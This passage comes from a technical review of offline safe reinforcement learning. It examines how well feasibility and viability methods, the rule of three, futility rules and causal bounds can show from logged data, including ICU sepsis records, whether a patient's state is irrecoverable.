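where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1 and $V_h(s')$ should be the lowest $Q_h$ over all actions in the next state. A minimum over all actions would include untried ones, for which the network's estimates may be far too low. Zheng and colleagues therefore aim for the minimum over actions in the data. A minimum over fewer actions can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so if the only safe action is untried, the state comes out as infeasible.

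FISOR approximates this restricted minimum by fitting $V_h$ with an asymmetric regression that gives actions safer than the current estimate nine times as much weight as the others. The experiments use −1 for a safe state, 25 for a violation and 0.99 for $\gamma$. Suppose every recorded action in some state leads either straight to a violation or to lasting safety. With those settings, a perfect fit puts the state's value below zero only if more than about 73% of the recorded actions were safe. If the decision-makers chose the safe action half of the time, FISOR would classify the state as infeasible even though the log contained many safe continuations from it.

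Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, reuse this feasibility value for data from an unknown behaviour policy, again restricting it to recorded actions. When they train their policy, they leave out steps where the state's value is infeasible but the action's is safe, because the two would contradict each other if the values were exact. When the values are estimated by asymmetric regression, however, these may be the steps where the action leads back to safety.

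"Infeasible" is also weaker than "irrecoverable". It means that some violation is unavoidable, but not every violation is permanent. In a navigation task, Zheng and colleagues show agents that start in the infeasible region, leave it and then head for the target. The two terms are closer in meaning if death is the only violation.

### A set that only shrinks

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the feasibility value with a series of yes-or-no questions. They start with $K_0$, the set of all states that are safe at the moment. Each round keeps only the states from which some action leads with certainty to a state still in the set:

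$$K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \{s : \text{some action } a \text{ has } P(K_k \mid s,a) = 1\}$$

After $k$ rounds, the set contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Under mild technical conditions, the sets shrink towards the true viable set $K_\infty$.

The version for logs can't check every action, so in each round a network estimates how often the recorded decision-makers moved safely from a state into the previous round's set. A state stays in the set if that share is at least $p_{\min}$, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. They also keep a recorded state in round $k$ if its own trajectory continued safely for at least $k$ more steps.

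Their theorem concerns the learned sets $\hat K_k$ and any set $C$ of safe states in which the recorded decision-makers always had at least a probability $\alpha$ of moving safely to another state in $C$. It says that

$$C \subseteq \bigcap_{k} \hat K_k \subseteq K_\infty$$

The second inclusion means that every state that survives all the rounds is viable. It requires that transitions be deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the network overestimate the share by less than $p_{\min}$. A state with no safe continuation has a true share of zero, so an error that small can't keep it in the set.

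The first inclusion limits which states the method can wrongly exclude, and it depends on the behaviour policy. It holds if $\alpha$ is at least $p_{\min}$ plus the largest amount by which the network underestimates the share. Exclusion shows that a state is lost only if $C$ is the whole viable set. For $C$ to be the whole viable set, the decision-makers must have chosen a safe continuation often enough in every viable state, including those where they thought there was none. An analyst can't check this against the log without already knowing which states are viable.

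Suppose a car passes point A and then point B, with an obstacle ahead. At B, it is too late to brake, but swerving would avoid the obstacle. Every driver in the log coasted from A to B and then braked. The first round removes B from the set because B has no recorded safe continuation. The second round removes A because its only recorded successor is gone. The third removes the state before A, unless some drivers turned off there. All of these states were viable, because a driver could have swerved at B. A later round can remove a state that was wrongly kept, but it can't restore one that was wrongly removed. Wang and Zhang say they protect witnesses because of this asymmetry, but protection doesn't help here because no driver in the log swerved.

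The assumption of deterministic transitions matters for medicine. If the recorded state and action fix the next state, unrecorded factors cannot affect it, so the theorem rules out hidden confounding by assumption. If chance also affects the next state, a state belongs to the viable set only if some policy reduces the risk of failure to zero. That would exclude a patient with a 99% chance of survival under the best care, along with nearly everyone in intensive care.

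Wang and Zhang tested the method on a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They could compute the true viable set around a circular obstacle numerically. The log had 200,000 steps. Steering was random or at its extremes, and many starting points were near the obstacle, so the log covered the important actions far better than a log of careful drivers would. They also ran FVI, a method given the car's equations.

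| Method | Overlap with the true set | Lost states kept as viable | Viable states excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% |
| FVI (equations known) | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% |

The overlap is the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together. Monotone Viability Learning matched FVI in about one sixty-fifth of the training time. It classified 0.42% of lost states as viable, so the learned set was not entirely inside the true one, and some condition of the theorem did not quite hold for the trained networks.

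Exclusion is less reliable than the last column suggests. The three percentages together imply that the test had only about one lost state for every ten viable ones. On that estimate, roughly a third of the states that FISOR excluded were viable, as were about 6% of those that Monotone Viability Learning excluded. Both error rates come from a log with unusually good coverage.

Monotone Viability Learning stayed within the cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. With the limit set at 1, its average cost was 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks, compared with 0.17 and 0.38 for FISOR. Its average rewards were also higher. But these benchmarks evaluate the final policy, which can be very safe even if it avoids many states that were never dangerous. Zheng and colleagues accept a feasible region that is too small because it favours safe policies. That is sensible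 for a car that can take another road, but a poor basis for deciding whether to continue treating a patient who is already in an excluded state.

### Successes as labels, failures as unknowns

Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, treat failures more cautiously. They consider tasks that end in success or failure, and call a state-action pair *feasible* if the best policy would still have some chance of success afterwards, and *catastrophic* otherwise. A state is catastrophic if all its actions are, which is the strict definition of a dead-end.

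Every pair in a successful trajectory must be feasible. A failed trajectory may contain a catastrophic action, or only bad luck and a mistake later on. Irpan and colleagues therefore label the pairs from successes as positive and leave all pairs from failures without a label. Statisticians call this *positive-unlabelled* learning. If a classifier calls some pairs feasible, the share of all pairs that it wrongly calls feasible is

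$$\varepsilon = \Pr(\text{called feasible}) - p \cdot \Pr(\text{called feasible} \mid \text{truly feasible})$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs that truly are feasible. The log supplies the first term. It can supply the last one only if the pairs from successes are a fair sample of all feasible pairs, which they may not be if doctors succeeded mainly with the easier patients.

The log doesn't determine $p$. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs come from successes, and a classifier calls 700 of the 1,000 feasible, including 90% of the successful ones. Assume it also recognizes 90% of all feasible pairs. If 60% of all pairs are truly feasible, the classifier wrongly calls 160 pairs feasible. If 75% are, it wrongly calls only 25 feasible. The log would be the same in both cases because it doesn't show how many of the failures could have been successes.

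Irpan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by setting $p$ to 1. They aim to rank policies, so the errors that matter are those made along the path of an expert who never chooses a catastrophic action. The ranking worked well with real robots. They scored 15 programs for grasping objects on 4,000 recorded attempts, 40% of them successful, and compared the scores with the programs' actual success rates, which ranged from 17% to 91%. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the better version of the score and 0.50 for the best alternative. In a simulated decision tree where random actions often replaced the chosen ones, the correlation fell to between 0.18 and 0.39. But with $p$ fixed at 1, the score can't be used to estimate how many states are dead-ends. Irpan and colleagues also warn that the score can be pessimistic when feasible actions in the data have no label.

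### If nobody tried the right action

The car at point B shows how the methods differ. Swerving would have saved it, but no driver in the log swerved. In the table, we assume that the networks have nothing similar to B to generalise from.

| Method | Result for B | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-end Discovery | Dead-end or safe | The value that the program gives untried actions at the start |
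| Precedence | The step from A to B is irreversible | No driver went from B back to A |
| FISOR | Infeasible | The minimum covers only braking |
| Monotone Viability Learning | Excluded, and A with it | No recorded safe continuation and no witness |
| Positive-unlabelled classification | Braking has no label | The attempts failed, which may or may not have been avoidable |

Precedence would give the same result if every driver had swerved and driven on safely, since none of them would have returned to A. FISOR and Monotone Viability Learning estimate the right quantity, but only for the actions that drivers took. With real networks, the result for B also depends on nearby states. If drivers swerved successfully at points that look like B, a network may class B as safe even if the road there were icy and the log did not record ice.

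Positive-unlabelled classification doesn't determine whether braking at B was a mistake, and it has no data on swerving. It therefore avoids a false verdict, but it doesn't show how far above zero the best recovery probability could be. Showing that requires explicit bounds for the untried action.

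## What zero recorded recoveries can show

Before setting bounds on untried actions, we consider how much a log can establish about an action that people took many times without success. We assume for now that there are no hidden confounders.

### The rule of three

Suppose each patient who receives a treatment has the same chance $p$ of recovery, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ patients die is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the deaths:

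$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This value is the *95% upper confidence limit*, and statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths. The rule works well for more than 30 patients.

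For the 200 patients with very low blood pressure and failing kidneys, the upper limit on the chance of recovery is 1.5%. If the true chance were higher, 200 deaths in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. A threshold of 1% for "irrecoverable" requires about 300 deaths with no recoveries, and a threshold of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Each treatment has its own upper limit on the recovery probability. If 190 of the patients received the first drug and 10 the second, the limits are 1.6% and 26%. The best recovery probability is that of the better drug, so the log is consistent with a value as high as 26%, and more deaths on the first drug would not lower that figure.

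An upper limit on a rate is not an estimate of that rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits out of caution may lead to worse decisions. For example, a doctor who ranked drugs by the upper limits on their success rates would prefer a drug that saved none of 10 patients to one that saved 200 out of 1,000, because the second drug's limit is lower, at about 22%.

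The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, which combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution describing what the analyst believed about $p$ beforehand. It favours priors based on knowledge, partly because supposedly neutral ones give different results. After 100 failures, the expected chance of recovery is 1 in 102 under a uniform prior and 1 in 202 under the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice. A threshold of 0.7% lies between these estimates, so the two priors lead to opposite conclusions.

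### Futile after a hundred failures

In 1990, Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it failed in the last 100 cases, counting both published data and their own experience (summarised in Smith 1993, *Futile medical treatment and patient consent*). The rule of three then gives an upper limit of three successes per 100 comparable cases. A treatment can be futile by this standard even if the patient's state is recoverable, since another treatment might work.

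Many of the objections concern who should choose the number. Smith reports that John Lantos and colleagues argued that a precise definition was impossible because doctors interpret similar statistics differently and disagree about the goals of treatment. Truog (2009) points out in *Medical Futility* that medical school does not teach physicians whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth taking. In a Japanese survey, *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, 41% of physicians and 34% of laypeople named no threshold. Thresholds of 1% or less were more common among laypeople (27.0%) than among physicians (17.9%), so some patients would want to continue treatment at odds where their doctors would stop.

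Defenders reply that certainty is never available and doctors have to stop at some point. If a treatment works once in a hundred cases, 99 patients go through it without benefit, and some treatments do harm; resuscitation, for example, can break ribs. They accept that the figure of 100 is a convention and that doctors or society could make it stricter. When critical-care organisations later rejected the term "medical futility", Schneiderman defended it in *The abuse of futility* as an honest acknowledgement that medicine has limits, which leads naturally to comfort care. Jecker (2023) still defends the concept.

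A convention is a reasonable answer to the objection about values if people state it openly. But the rule also has a statistical flaw if doctors apply it as a running check on their last 100 cases. A treatment that saves one patient in 50 will eventually fail 100 times in a row by chance, on average after about 330 cases. Doctors who then stop using the treatment will not see the later successes that would have shown their mistake.

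Deciding which cases are comparable is an even bigger problem. One rule for stopping resuscitation after a cardiac arrest in hospital predicts that a patient has no chance of leaving alive if nobody witnessed the arrest, the first heart rhythm was not one that a shock can treat, and the pulse did not return within 10 minutes of chest compressions. *Reexamination of the UN10 Rule to Discontinue Resuscitation During In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Petek, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) compared the rule's original results with those from a US registry covering 716 hospitals.

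| Data | Patients who met the rule | Survived to discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Original study (1999) | 119 | 0 |
| Validation at one hospital (2001) | 269 | 3 (1.1%) |
| National registry (2000–2016) | 15,838 | 1,005 (6.3%) |

The first row gives an upper limit of 2.5%, less than half the registry's survival rate of 6.3%. Of the registry's survivors, 754 left hospital without severe neurological disability. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the absence of survivors among the original 119 patients, because a true rate of 6.3% would produce that result only about once in 2,400 tries. Petek and colleagues suggest that treatment had improved and that the use of do-not-resuscitate orders had changed. The limit from the rule of three was correct for patients like the original 119, but the later patients differed from them in ways that affected survival.

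Researchers can also produce a zero by searching for one. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* (Karam, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews criteria for stopping transfusions in severely bleeding patients. Some combinations of measurements, such as very low blood pressure with very high lactate, reach a positive predictive value of 100%, meaning no recorded patient who met them survived. If only 20 patients met a combination, the upper limit on the survival rate is still 14%. Reaching 100% was an explicit goal of this work, but the rule of three assumes that researchers choose the group before they count. Suppose they tried 30 combinations, each with 20 separate patients and a true survival rate of 10%. On average, three or four of the combinations would have no survivors by chance.

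### From single treatments to whole courses

To show that a state is irrecoverable, an analyst has to rule out every course of treatment. The 72-hour window in Fatemi and colleagues' sepsis study contains 18 four-hour steps, each with 25 possible dose combinations, so there are $25^{18}$, or about $10^{25}$, different courses. Observing 300 failures of each would take far more patients than have ever lived.

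The recursion for the best recovery probability avoids this problem. It works backwards from the endings one step at a time (*dynamic programming*) and needs only the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In ICU-Sepsis that means 713 × 25 = 17,825 state-action pairs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys how much data such calculations need. For a program that can explore freely, the number of trajectories needed grows with the number of states times the number of actions, not with the number of courses. With a fixed log, the number needed also depends on how well the log covers what the best policy would do.

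Dynamic programming relies on the recorded state containing everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose drug 2 saves only patients who have already had drug 1, and doctors never give both drugs to the same patient. If the state leaves out earlier treatment, the log may contain thousands of records of drug 2 in that state, all followed by death. Dynamic programming would then treat drug 2 as useless there, although nobody had tried giving it after drug 1.

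Even with a complete state, a zero for a single pair can be weak evidence. A supported pair in ICU-Sepsis may have only 21 records. If none of them led to a state from which recovery is possible, the upper limit on the chance of such a step is 13%. If a patient stayed in the original state for ten blocks under the same treatment, a 13% chance per block would give a 76% chance of leaving it for a state from which recovery is possible.

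### Bounds for every way of filling the gaps

Survival rates in ICU-Sepsis differed greatly depending on whether the unsupported pairs were filled in with the average of the supported actions (the mean rule) or with immediate death (the terminate rule). Alif and colleagues asked what the supported pairs imply about a policy under every possible way of filling in the rest.

Write $J(\pi)$ for the true share of patients whom policy $\pi$ saves, and $J_{\text{term}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$ for the shares under the two rules. Let $p_\pi$ be the chance that the policy takes at least one unsupported action during a stay. The bracketing theorem has two parts:

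$$J_{\text{term}}(\pi) \le J(\pi) \le J_{\text{term}}(\pi) + p_\pi \quad \text{(always)}$$

$$J(\pi) \le J_{\text{mean}}(\pi) \quad \text{(if there is no hidden benefit)}$$

The lower bound holds because no outcome after an unsupported action can be worse than death. The upper bound in the first line comes from assuming that every patient who receives an unsupported action survives.

*No hidden benefit* means that taking an unsupported action once and then following the policy is no better on average than taking the supported actions that stand in for it. This holds, for example, if rare treatments work like the usual ones but carry some extra risk of death. Depending on the extra risk, the true value could be anywhere between the values the two rules give, so the supported pairs cannot narrow the range further.

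The table gives the percentage of patients saved under each assumption. BCQ is a standard method for learning a policy from a log.

| Policy | Unsupported actions fatal | Upper end, no hidden benefit | Upper end, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy limited to supported actions | 87.51 | 87.51 | 87.51 |
| BCQ, supported actions only | 80.34 | 80.34 | 80.34 |
| BCQ, all actions allowed | 70.50 | 80.15 | 83.82 |
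| Clinicians | 41.58 | 78.18 | 89.20 |
| Random | 0.84 | 78.01 | 99.73 |

Alif and colleagues call a comparison *certified* if one policy's lower end is above the other's upper end. The best supported policy beats unrestricted BCQ without any assumption, since its lower end is 87.51 and unrestricted BCQ's upper end is 83.82. Restricted BCQ beats unrestricted BCQ only if there is no hidden benefit, and then by just 0.19 percentage points.

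The *breakdown value* measures how fragile such a result is. For the unrestricted version of BCQ, the largest possible hidden benefit is 83.82 − 80.15 = 3.67 points. The 0.19-point lead is about 5% of that, so the breakdown value is about 0.05. If the hidden benefit of rare treatments were more than about 5% of its largest possible value, it would no longer be possible to tell from the log which version is better.

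Most comparisons were fragile. Alif and colleagues simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 stays each and used 20 learning methods to produce 50 policies from each dataset. Among pairs in which at least one policy sometimes took unsupported actions, they could certify 46.3% by assuming no hidden benefit, but only 6.6% without that assumption. Half of the comparisons that needed the assumption had a breakdown value of 0.09 or less. In a separate set of 19 policies, they could not certify any as better than the random policy without the assumption.

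They also tested the method on problems with known answers. In a sepsis simulator, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong, including 41,907 that relied on the assumption. They then built hidden benefit into some randomly generated decision problems, and 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong. The breakdown value was a useful warning there, because only 3% of these comparisons with a value above 0.5 were wrong.

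These tests used the exact results of the supported actions, which an analyst with a real log has to estimate. With estimated results, about one certified comparison in ten was wrong. Most errors were in comparisons between policies that never took unsupported actions, so better bounds for those actions would not have helped. In one setting with only 2,000 simulated stays, five methods had 89 certified wins over a sixth method, all of them wrong. Strict confidence bounds on the supported pairs avoided such errors, but they covered 94% to 100% of the possible range and certified nothing. Leaving diabetes out of the recorded state raised the error rate from 7.5% to 43.7%, and the intervals showed no sign of the problem.

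### A dead-end needs the upper end

Alif and colleagues compare policies across all patients, but the theorem also holds for stays that begin in a single state. If the supported actions alone give a 30% chance of recovery from that state, the best recovery probability is at least 30%, whatever the effects of the unsupported actions. So a lower bound above zero shows that a state is recoverable, provided that the estimates are right and the state is complete.

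To show that a state is irrecoverable, the analyst needs a low upper bound on the best recovery probability. Suppose that every supported action in a state leads to certain death. A policy that immediately takes an unsupported action has $p_\pi = 1$, so both its chance of success and the best recovery probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Assuming no hidden benefit would bring the upper end down to zero. But the supported actions here save nobody, so assuming this means assuming that the untried treatments save nobody either, which is what the analyst set out to show. The breakdown value is also small. The largest possible hidden benefit is 100 percentage points, but a verdict that the chance of recovery is below 1% fails if an untried treatment raises the chance by one percentage point. Hidden confounding would make the results of the supported actions uncertain as well.

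### Pessimism about untried actions

Many methods in *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed log, deliberately use something close to the lower end. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes the common principle as optimising a lower bound on performance that penalises actions leading outside the data. Some methods subtract a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is how many times the log contains the action in that state. Others remove rare actions altogether.

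The penalty that Killian and colleagues added to Dead-end Discovery is of the same kind. Such caution is appropriate when choosing a treatment, but these methods give an untried drug a low score by design, and the score would be just as low if the drug cured everyone.

Li and colleagues show how strongly this pessimism can shape what a program learns. They trained programs on logs of a simulated hopping robot that should move forward quickly without falling, but replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. The resulting policies often did much better than the recorded behaviour, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged that. Li and colleagues found similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

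Li and colleagues explain the result with a small grid containing a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings in which the agent touched the lava stopped early, while the others continued to the end of the episode. The program assigned the worst possible result to any recording shorter than a full episode, so it learned to avoid the lava and reach the key even when every reward in the log was zero. They call this tendency to stay where the data continue a "survival instinct". It helps when recordings of bad behaviour end early, but they warn that a log can also be biased the other way, so that even correct rewards lead to bad behaviour.

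Because the log in the zero-reward experiment contained no information about which outcomes were good, any low values the program learned could reflect only where the recordings stopped or became sparse. A pessimistic method can produce low values from a hospital log for the same reason, so a low value is not evidence that a patient is beyond recovery. Li and colleagues' guarantees also assume that the log covers everything the best policy would do, so they cannot help determine whether a path to recovery exists outside the log.

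Tests on ICU-Sepsis can't measure the benefits lost through this caution. Alif and colleagues prove that no policy does better than the best policy limited to supported actions, under either the mean rule or the terminate rule. A program can therefore ignore unsupported treatments without lowering its best possible score on the benchmark, even if some of those treatments would save real patients.

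To judge whether a state is recoverable, an analyst can calculate its best recovery probability twice, first assuming that every unsupported action is fatal and then that every unsupported action is a certain cure. If the probability changes from 0 to 1, the log does not determine whether the state is recoverable. ICU-Sepsis has 713 states with 25 actions each, but only 2,238 supported state-action pairs. Since every state has at least one supported action, at most 63 states can have all 25 supported. The second calculation would therefore give a value of 1 to at least 650 states, whether or not any recorded patient recovered from them.

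## How hidden confounding hides a way back

The rule of three and the bounds for untried actions both relied on the assumption that an action's recorded results reflect its effect. If clinicians choose treatments using information that is missing from the log, a treatment can have hundreds of records and no recoveries even though it would have saved patients who did not receive it.

### A thousand patients and no recoveries

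Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state. Half are robust and half are frail, but the log doesn't record which patients are which. Surgery saves half of the robust patients and none of the frail ones, and standard care saves nobody. The clinicians can see who is frail. They treat surgery as a last resort for patients too weak to recover without it, so they operate on all the frail patients and none of the robust ones.

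| Group | Patients | Treatment in the log | Recorded recoveries | Recoveries if everyone had surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 500 | Standard care | 0 | 250 |
| Frail | 500 | Surgery | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0 | 250 |

All 1,000 patients in the log died, 500 after an operation and 500 after standard care. Yet operating on everyone would have saved 250 of them, or 25%. Operating only on the robust would have saved the same 250 and spared the frail a useless operation. The state's best recovery probability is therefore 25%.

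The logs contain records of both treatments. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate of each, but the true rate for surgery is about forty times that limit. Dead-end Discovery would learn a death value of −1 for both treatments, and the trajectory-reweighting formula would return zero for every policy. Adding a million patients treated by the same rule would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

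The error comes from who received the surgery. In each product below, the first number is the success rate of surgery in a group (robust, then frail), and the second is that group's share of the patients in the average:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid s, \text{surgery}) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid s, \text{do}(\text{surgery})) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

If surgery were useless for everyone, the log would be the same, so we can't tell from the log alone whether the patients were beyond help.

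Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, construct a similar pair of cases for a clinic with two treatments. Physicians give the first treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and the second to everyone else, and the log omits age. In one case, the first treatment would cure 40% of all patients and the second 30%. But the first works only in younger patients, who never receive it, so its recorded recovery rate is zero, while the second treatment's is 37.5%. In the other case, the log is identical but the first treatment cures nobody.

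They also simulated a program that could run its own trials of the two treatments. They gave it 5,000 of the clinic's records, which it counted as if they were trials. The program favoured the worse treatment, and 10,000 trials were barely enough to correct the bias. Without any records, the same program soon found the better treatment.

### Recoveries that hide a dead-end

Hidden confounding can also make irrecoverable patients look recoverable. Suppose the clinicians in the first example operate only on the robust patients. Of 500 operations, 250 succeed, so surgery has a recorded success rate of 50%. The state as a whole is recoverable, and the 250 successes are witnesses. But no treatment would save any of the frail patients, so an analyst would be badly wrong to quote the 50% to a frail patient's family.

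The recorded state may simply be the wrong unit. If $u$ is the hidden group and $R^*(s,u)$ is the best recovery probability within it, then

$$R^*(s) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\, R^*(s,u)$$

because the best policy may use information that the log omits. The sum is zero only if every hidden group is lost, and it is above zero if a single group can be saved. A state can also count as irrecoverable under the practical definition while containing people whom a known treatment would certainly save. If one patient in 200 belongs to such a group and the rest are lost, the best recovery probability is 0.5%, which is below a threshold of 1%.

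Dividing states only by what someone could find out before the decision is more useful than dividing them until each contains one patient, for whom the log could never show the results of two treatments. If a bedside test can detect frailty, robust and frail patients belong in separate states. If nobody can tell them apart, each patient's chance with surgery is 25% as far as anyone knows, and the original state is the right one to use when deciding whether to operate.

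Outside medicine, too, it matters who can see the hidden factor. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a grid in which wind can push an agent into lava. Some of the recordings come from a demonstrator that can sense the wind and takes a short, risky route only when the air is still, so the route looks safe in these recordings. A program that learns from them but cannot sense the wind keeps getting blown into the lava, and its only safe route is a longer one. The recorded crossings show that the short route can be taken safely, but only by an agent that can sense the wind.

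### The best case that a log allows

To find out how large the error could be, divide the patients in state $s$ into those who received action $a$ and those who received something else. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, introduced the resulting bounds, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the derivation. If everyone received $a$, the chance of recovery would be

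$$P(\text{recovery} \mid s, \text{do}(a)) = P(\text{recovery} \mid s, a)\,P(a \mid s) + q\,\bigl(1 - P(a \mid s)\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the chance that $a$ would have worked for the patients who received something else. The log supplies everything except $q$, and $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two values gives the *no-assumption bounds*:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid s, a)\,P(a \mid s) \;\le\; P(\text{recovery} \mid s, \text{do}(a)) \;\le\; P(\text{recovery} \mid s, a)\,P(a \mid s) + 1 - P(a \mid s)$$

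The distance between the bounds is the share of patients who received a different treatment. In the clinic, the first treatment's bounds are 0% and 80%, and the second's are 30% and 50%. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) computes the same kind of bounds for treatments with more levels. In an example with four levels, the chance of a good outcome under one of them could be anywhere from 2.3% to 88.2%.

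The upper bound also equals one minus the share of all patients who both received $a$ and died. A death after surgery therefore lowers the upper bound for surgery but does not change the upper bound for standard care.

If nobody who received $a$ recovered, the upper bound is $1 - P(a \mid s)$. With $K$ actions, the shares $P(a \mid s)$ add up to one, so the least-used action has a share of at most $1/K$. If there are no recorded recoveries at all, the upper bound for the best action is therefore

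$$1 - \min_a P(a \mid s) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

This bound is derived from Manski-type bounds, which concern one treatment at a time. It is at least 0.5 for two actions and at least 0.96 for the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis data. It doesn't depend on the number of patients, so it is the same after five million deaths as after 500. It is higher when the treatments are used unevenly. If doctors gave one of the 25 combinations to only one patient in 1,000, that combination could still work for 99.9% of patients. For the bound to fall below 0.01, each action would need to have gone to more than 99% of patients, which is impossible with two or more actions.

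The bound $1 - 1/K$ understates the problem because it is the lowest possible upper bound on recovery when everyone is given the same action. Suppose every patient who died after surgery would have lived with standard care, and every patient who died after standard care would have lived with surgery. If the two groups are equal in size, giving everyone the same treatment would save half of the patients, but a clinician who could tell the groups apart would save them all. The best recovery probability includes what such a clinician could achieve, so its upper bound is 100% whenever the log contains two or more actions and no recoveries.

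Bareinboim and colleagues note that the bounds cannot be improved without further assumptions or data. They can still help choose between treatments. In a version of the clinic where the second treatment would cure only 10% of patients, the upper bound on its cure rate is 30%, below the 40% that the first would cure. A program that combined its own trials with these bounds settled on the first treatment almost immediately.

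One objection is that clinicians would have to be extraordinarily unlucky, or perverse, to give each treatment to exactly the people it could not help. Statisticians have long found worst-case bounds too cautious for everyday use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that Cochran tried such bounds in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and abandoned them for this reason. It adds that Manski's bounds on the difference between two treatments often include zero.

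The objection is fair, and the 96% bound is not a forecast. But to replace it with a lower figure, the analyst has to assume something about how the clinicians chose treatments, for example that hidden information changed the odds of a treatment by no more than some factor. In the surgery example, the clinicians made a reasonable choice to keep a dangerous operation for the patients who seemed to need it most, and that was enough to hide a 25% chance of recovery.

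In intensive care, doctors sometimes thread a tube into a patient's heart to take measurements. This procedure, called right heart catheterization, has been controversial, and experts recommended it only when the best treatment was uncertain. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* reports that earlier studies that assumed no hidden confounders found that it raised deaths within 30 days. Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed for hidden confounding of any strength and found either no effect or a protective one. Their bounds were tight enough to be informative because they added an instrument, an outside variable that shifts the choice of treatment.

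Finer distinctions between doses make the problem worse. Fluids and vasopressors come in continuous amounts, which researchers simplified to five levels each in the sepsis data. $1 - 1/K$ approaches one as the number of possible doses grows. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, gives two systems with a continuous dose $x$ and a hidden factor $U$ whose square averages 1. In both, the recorded dose is always $-U/2$. The outcome is $-x^2 + U^2$ in the first system and $x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}U^2$ in the second. Since $U = -2x$ in the records, the outcome is $3x^2$ in both logs. But setting the dose would give an average outcome of $1 - x^2$ in the first system and $x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}$ in the second, so a dose of zero is best in the first and worst in the second.

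Zhang obtains useful bounds by assuming that neither the response nor the doctors' choices change too abruptly from one dose to the next. The analyst must specify in advance how fast each may change. Without some restriction of this kind, no method can give bounds narrower than the full range of outcomes for doses that doctors rarely or never gave.

### From one decision to many

A patient in intensive care passes through many decisions, and hidden information may influence each of them. Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply Manski's reasoning to every step. The standard recursion for values over time is known as the Bellman equation, and they call their version the *causal Bellman equation*. It gives a lower and an upper bound on the value of any chosen policy. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep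 Reinforcement Learning*, extend the lower bound to the best policy. For the chance of recovery, it becomes

$$L(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, P(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,L(s') + \bigl(1 - P(a \mid s)\bigr)\,\min_{s'} L(s') \Bigr]$$

The first term covers patients whose doctors gave them $a$, and their next states are in the log. The second covers everyone else, on the assumption that $a$ would have sent them to the worst possible state. Here that state is death, which has a value of 0, so only the first term remains.

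The lower bound falls quickly as decisions accumulate. Suppose patients pass through ten states, doctors choose between two drugs equally often in each, and everyone recovers. The lower bound in the first state is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. It is this low because the doctors might have known, at every step, which drug would work for that patient and that the other would be fatal. A policy that uses only the recorded state might then do almost no better than guessing.

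In this example, though, the best possible chance of recovering from the first state is 100%, because the doctors' own policy achieved it. The 0.1% bound applies only to policies limited to the recorded information. The recorded recoveries are stronger evidence than this bound about whether a way back exists.

Zhang and Bareinboim tested their equations in a windy grid without lava, where an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. The recorded agent sensed the wind and allowed for it, while the policy under evaluation always headed for the goal. Three standard methods misestimated the policy's value from these records, but the bounds contained the true value.

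### Confounded Pong and eleven other games

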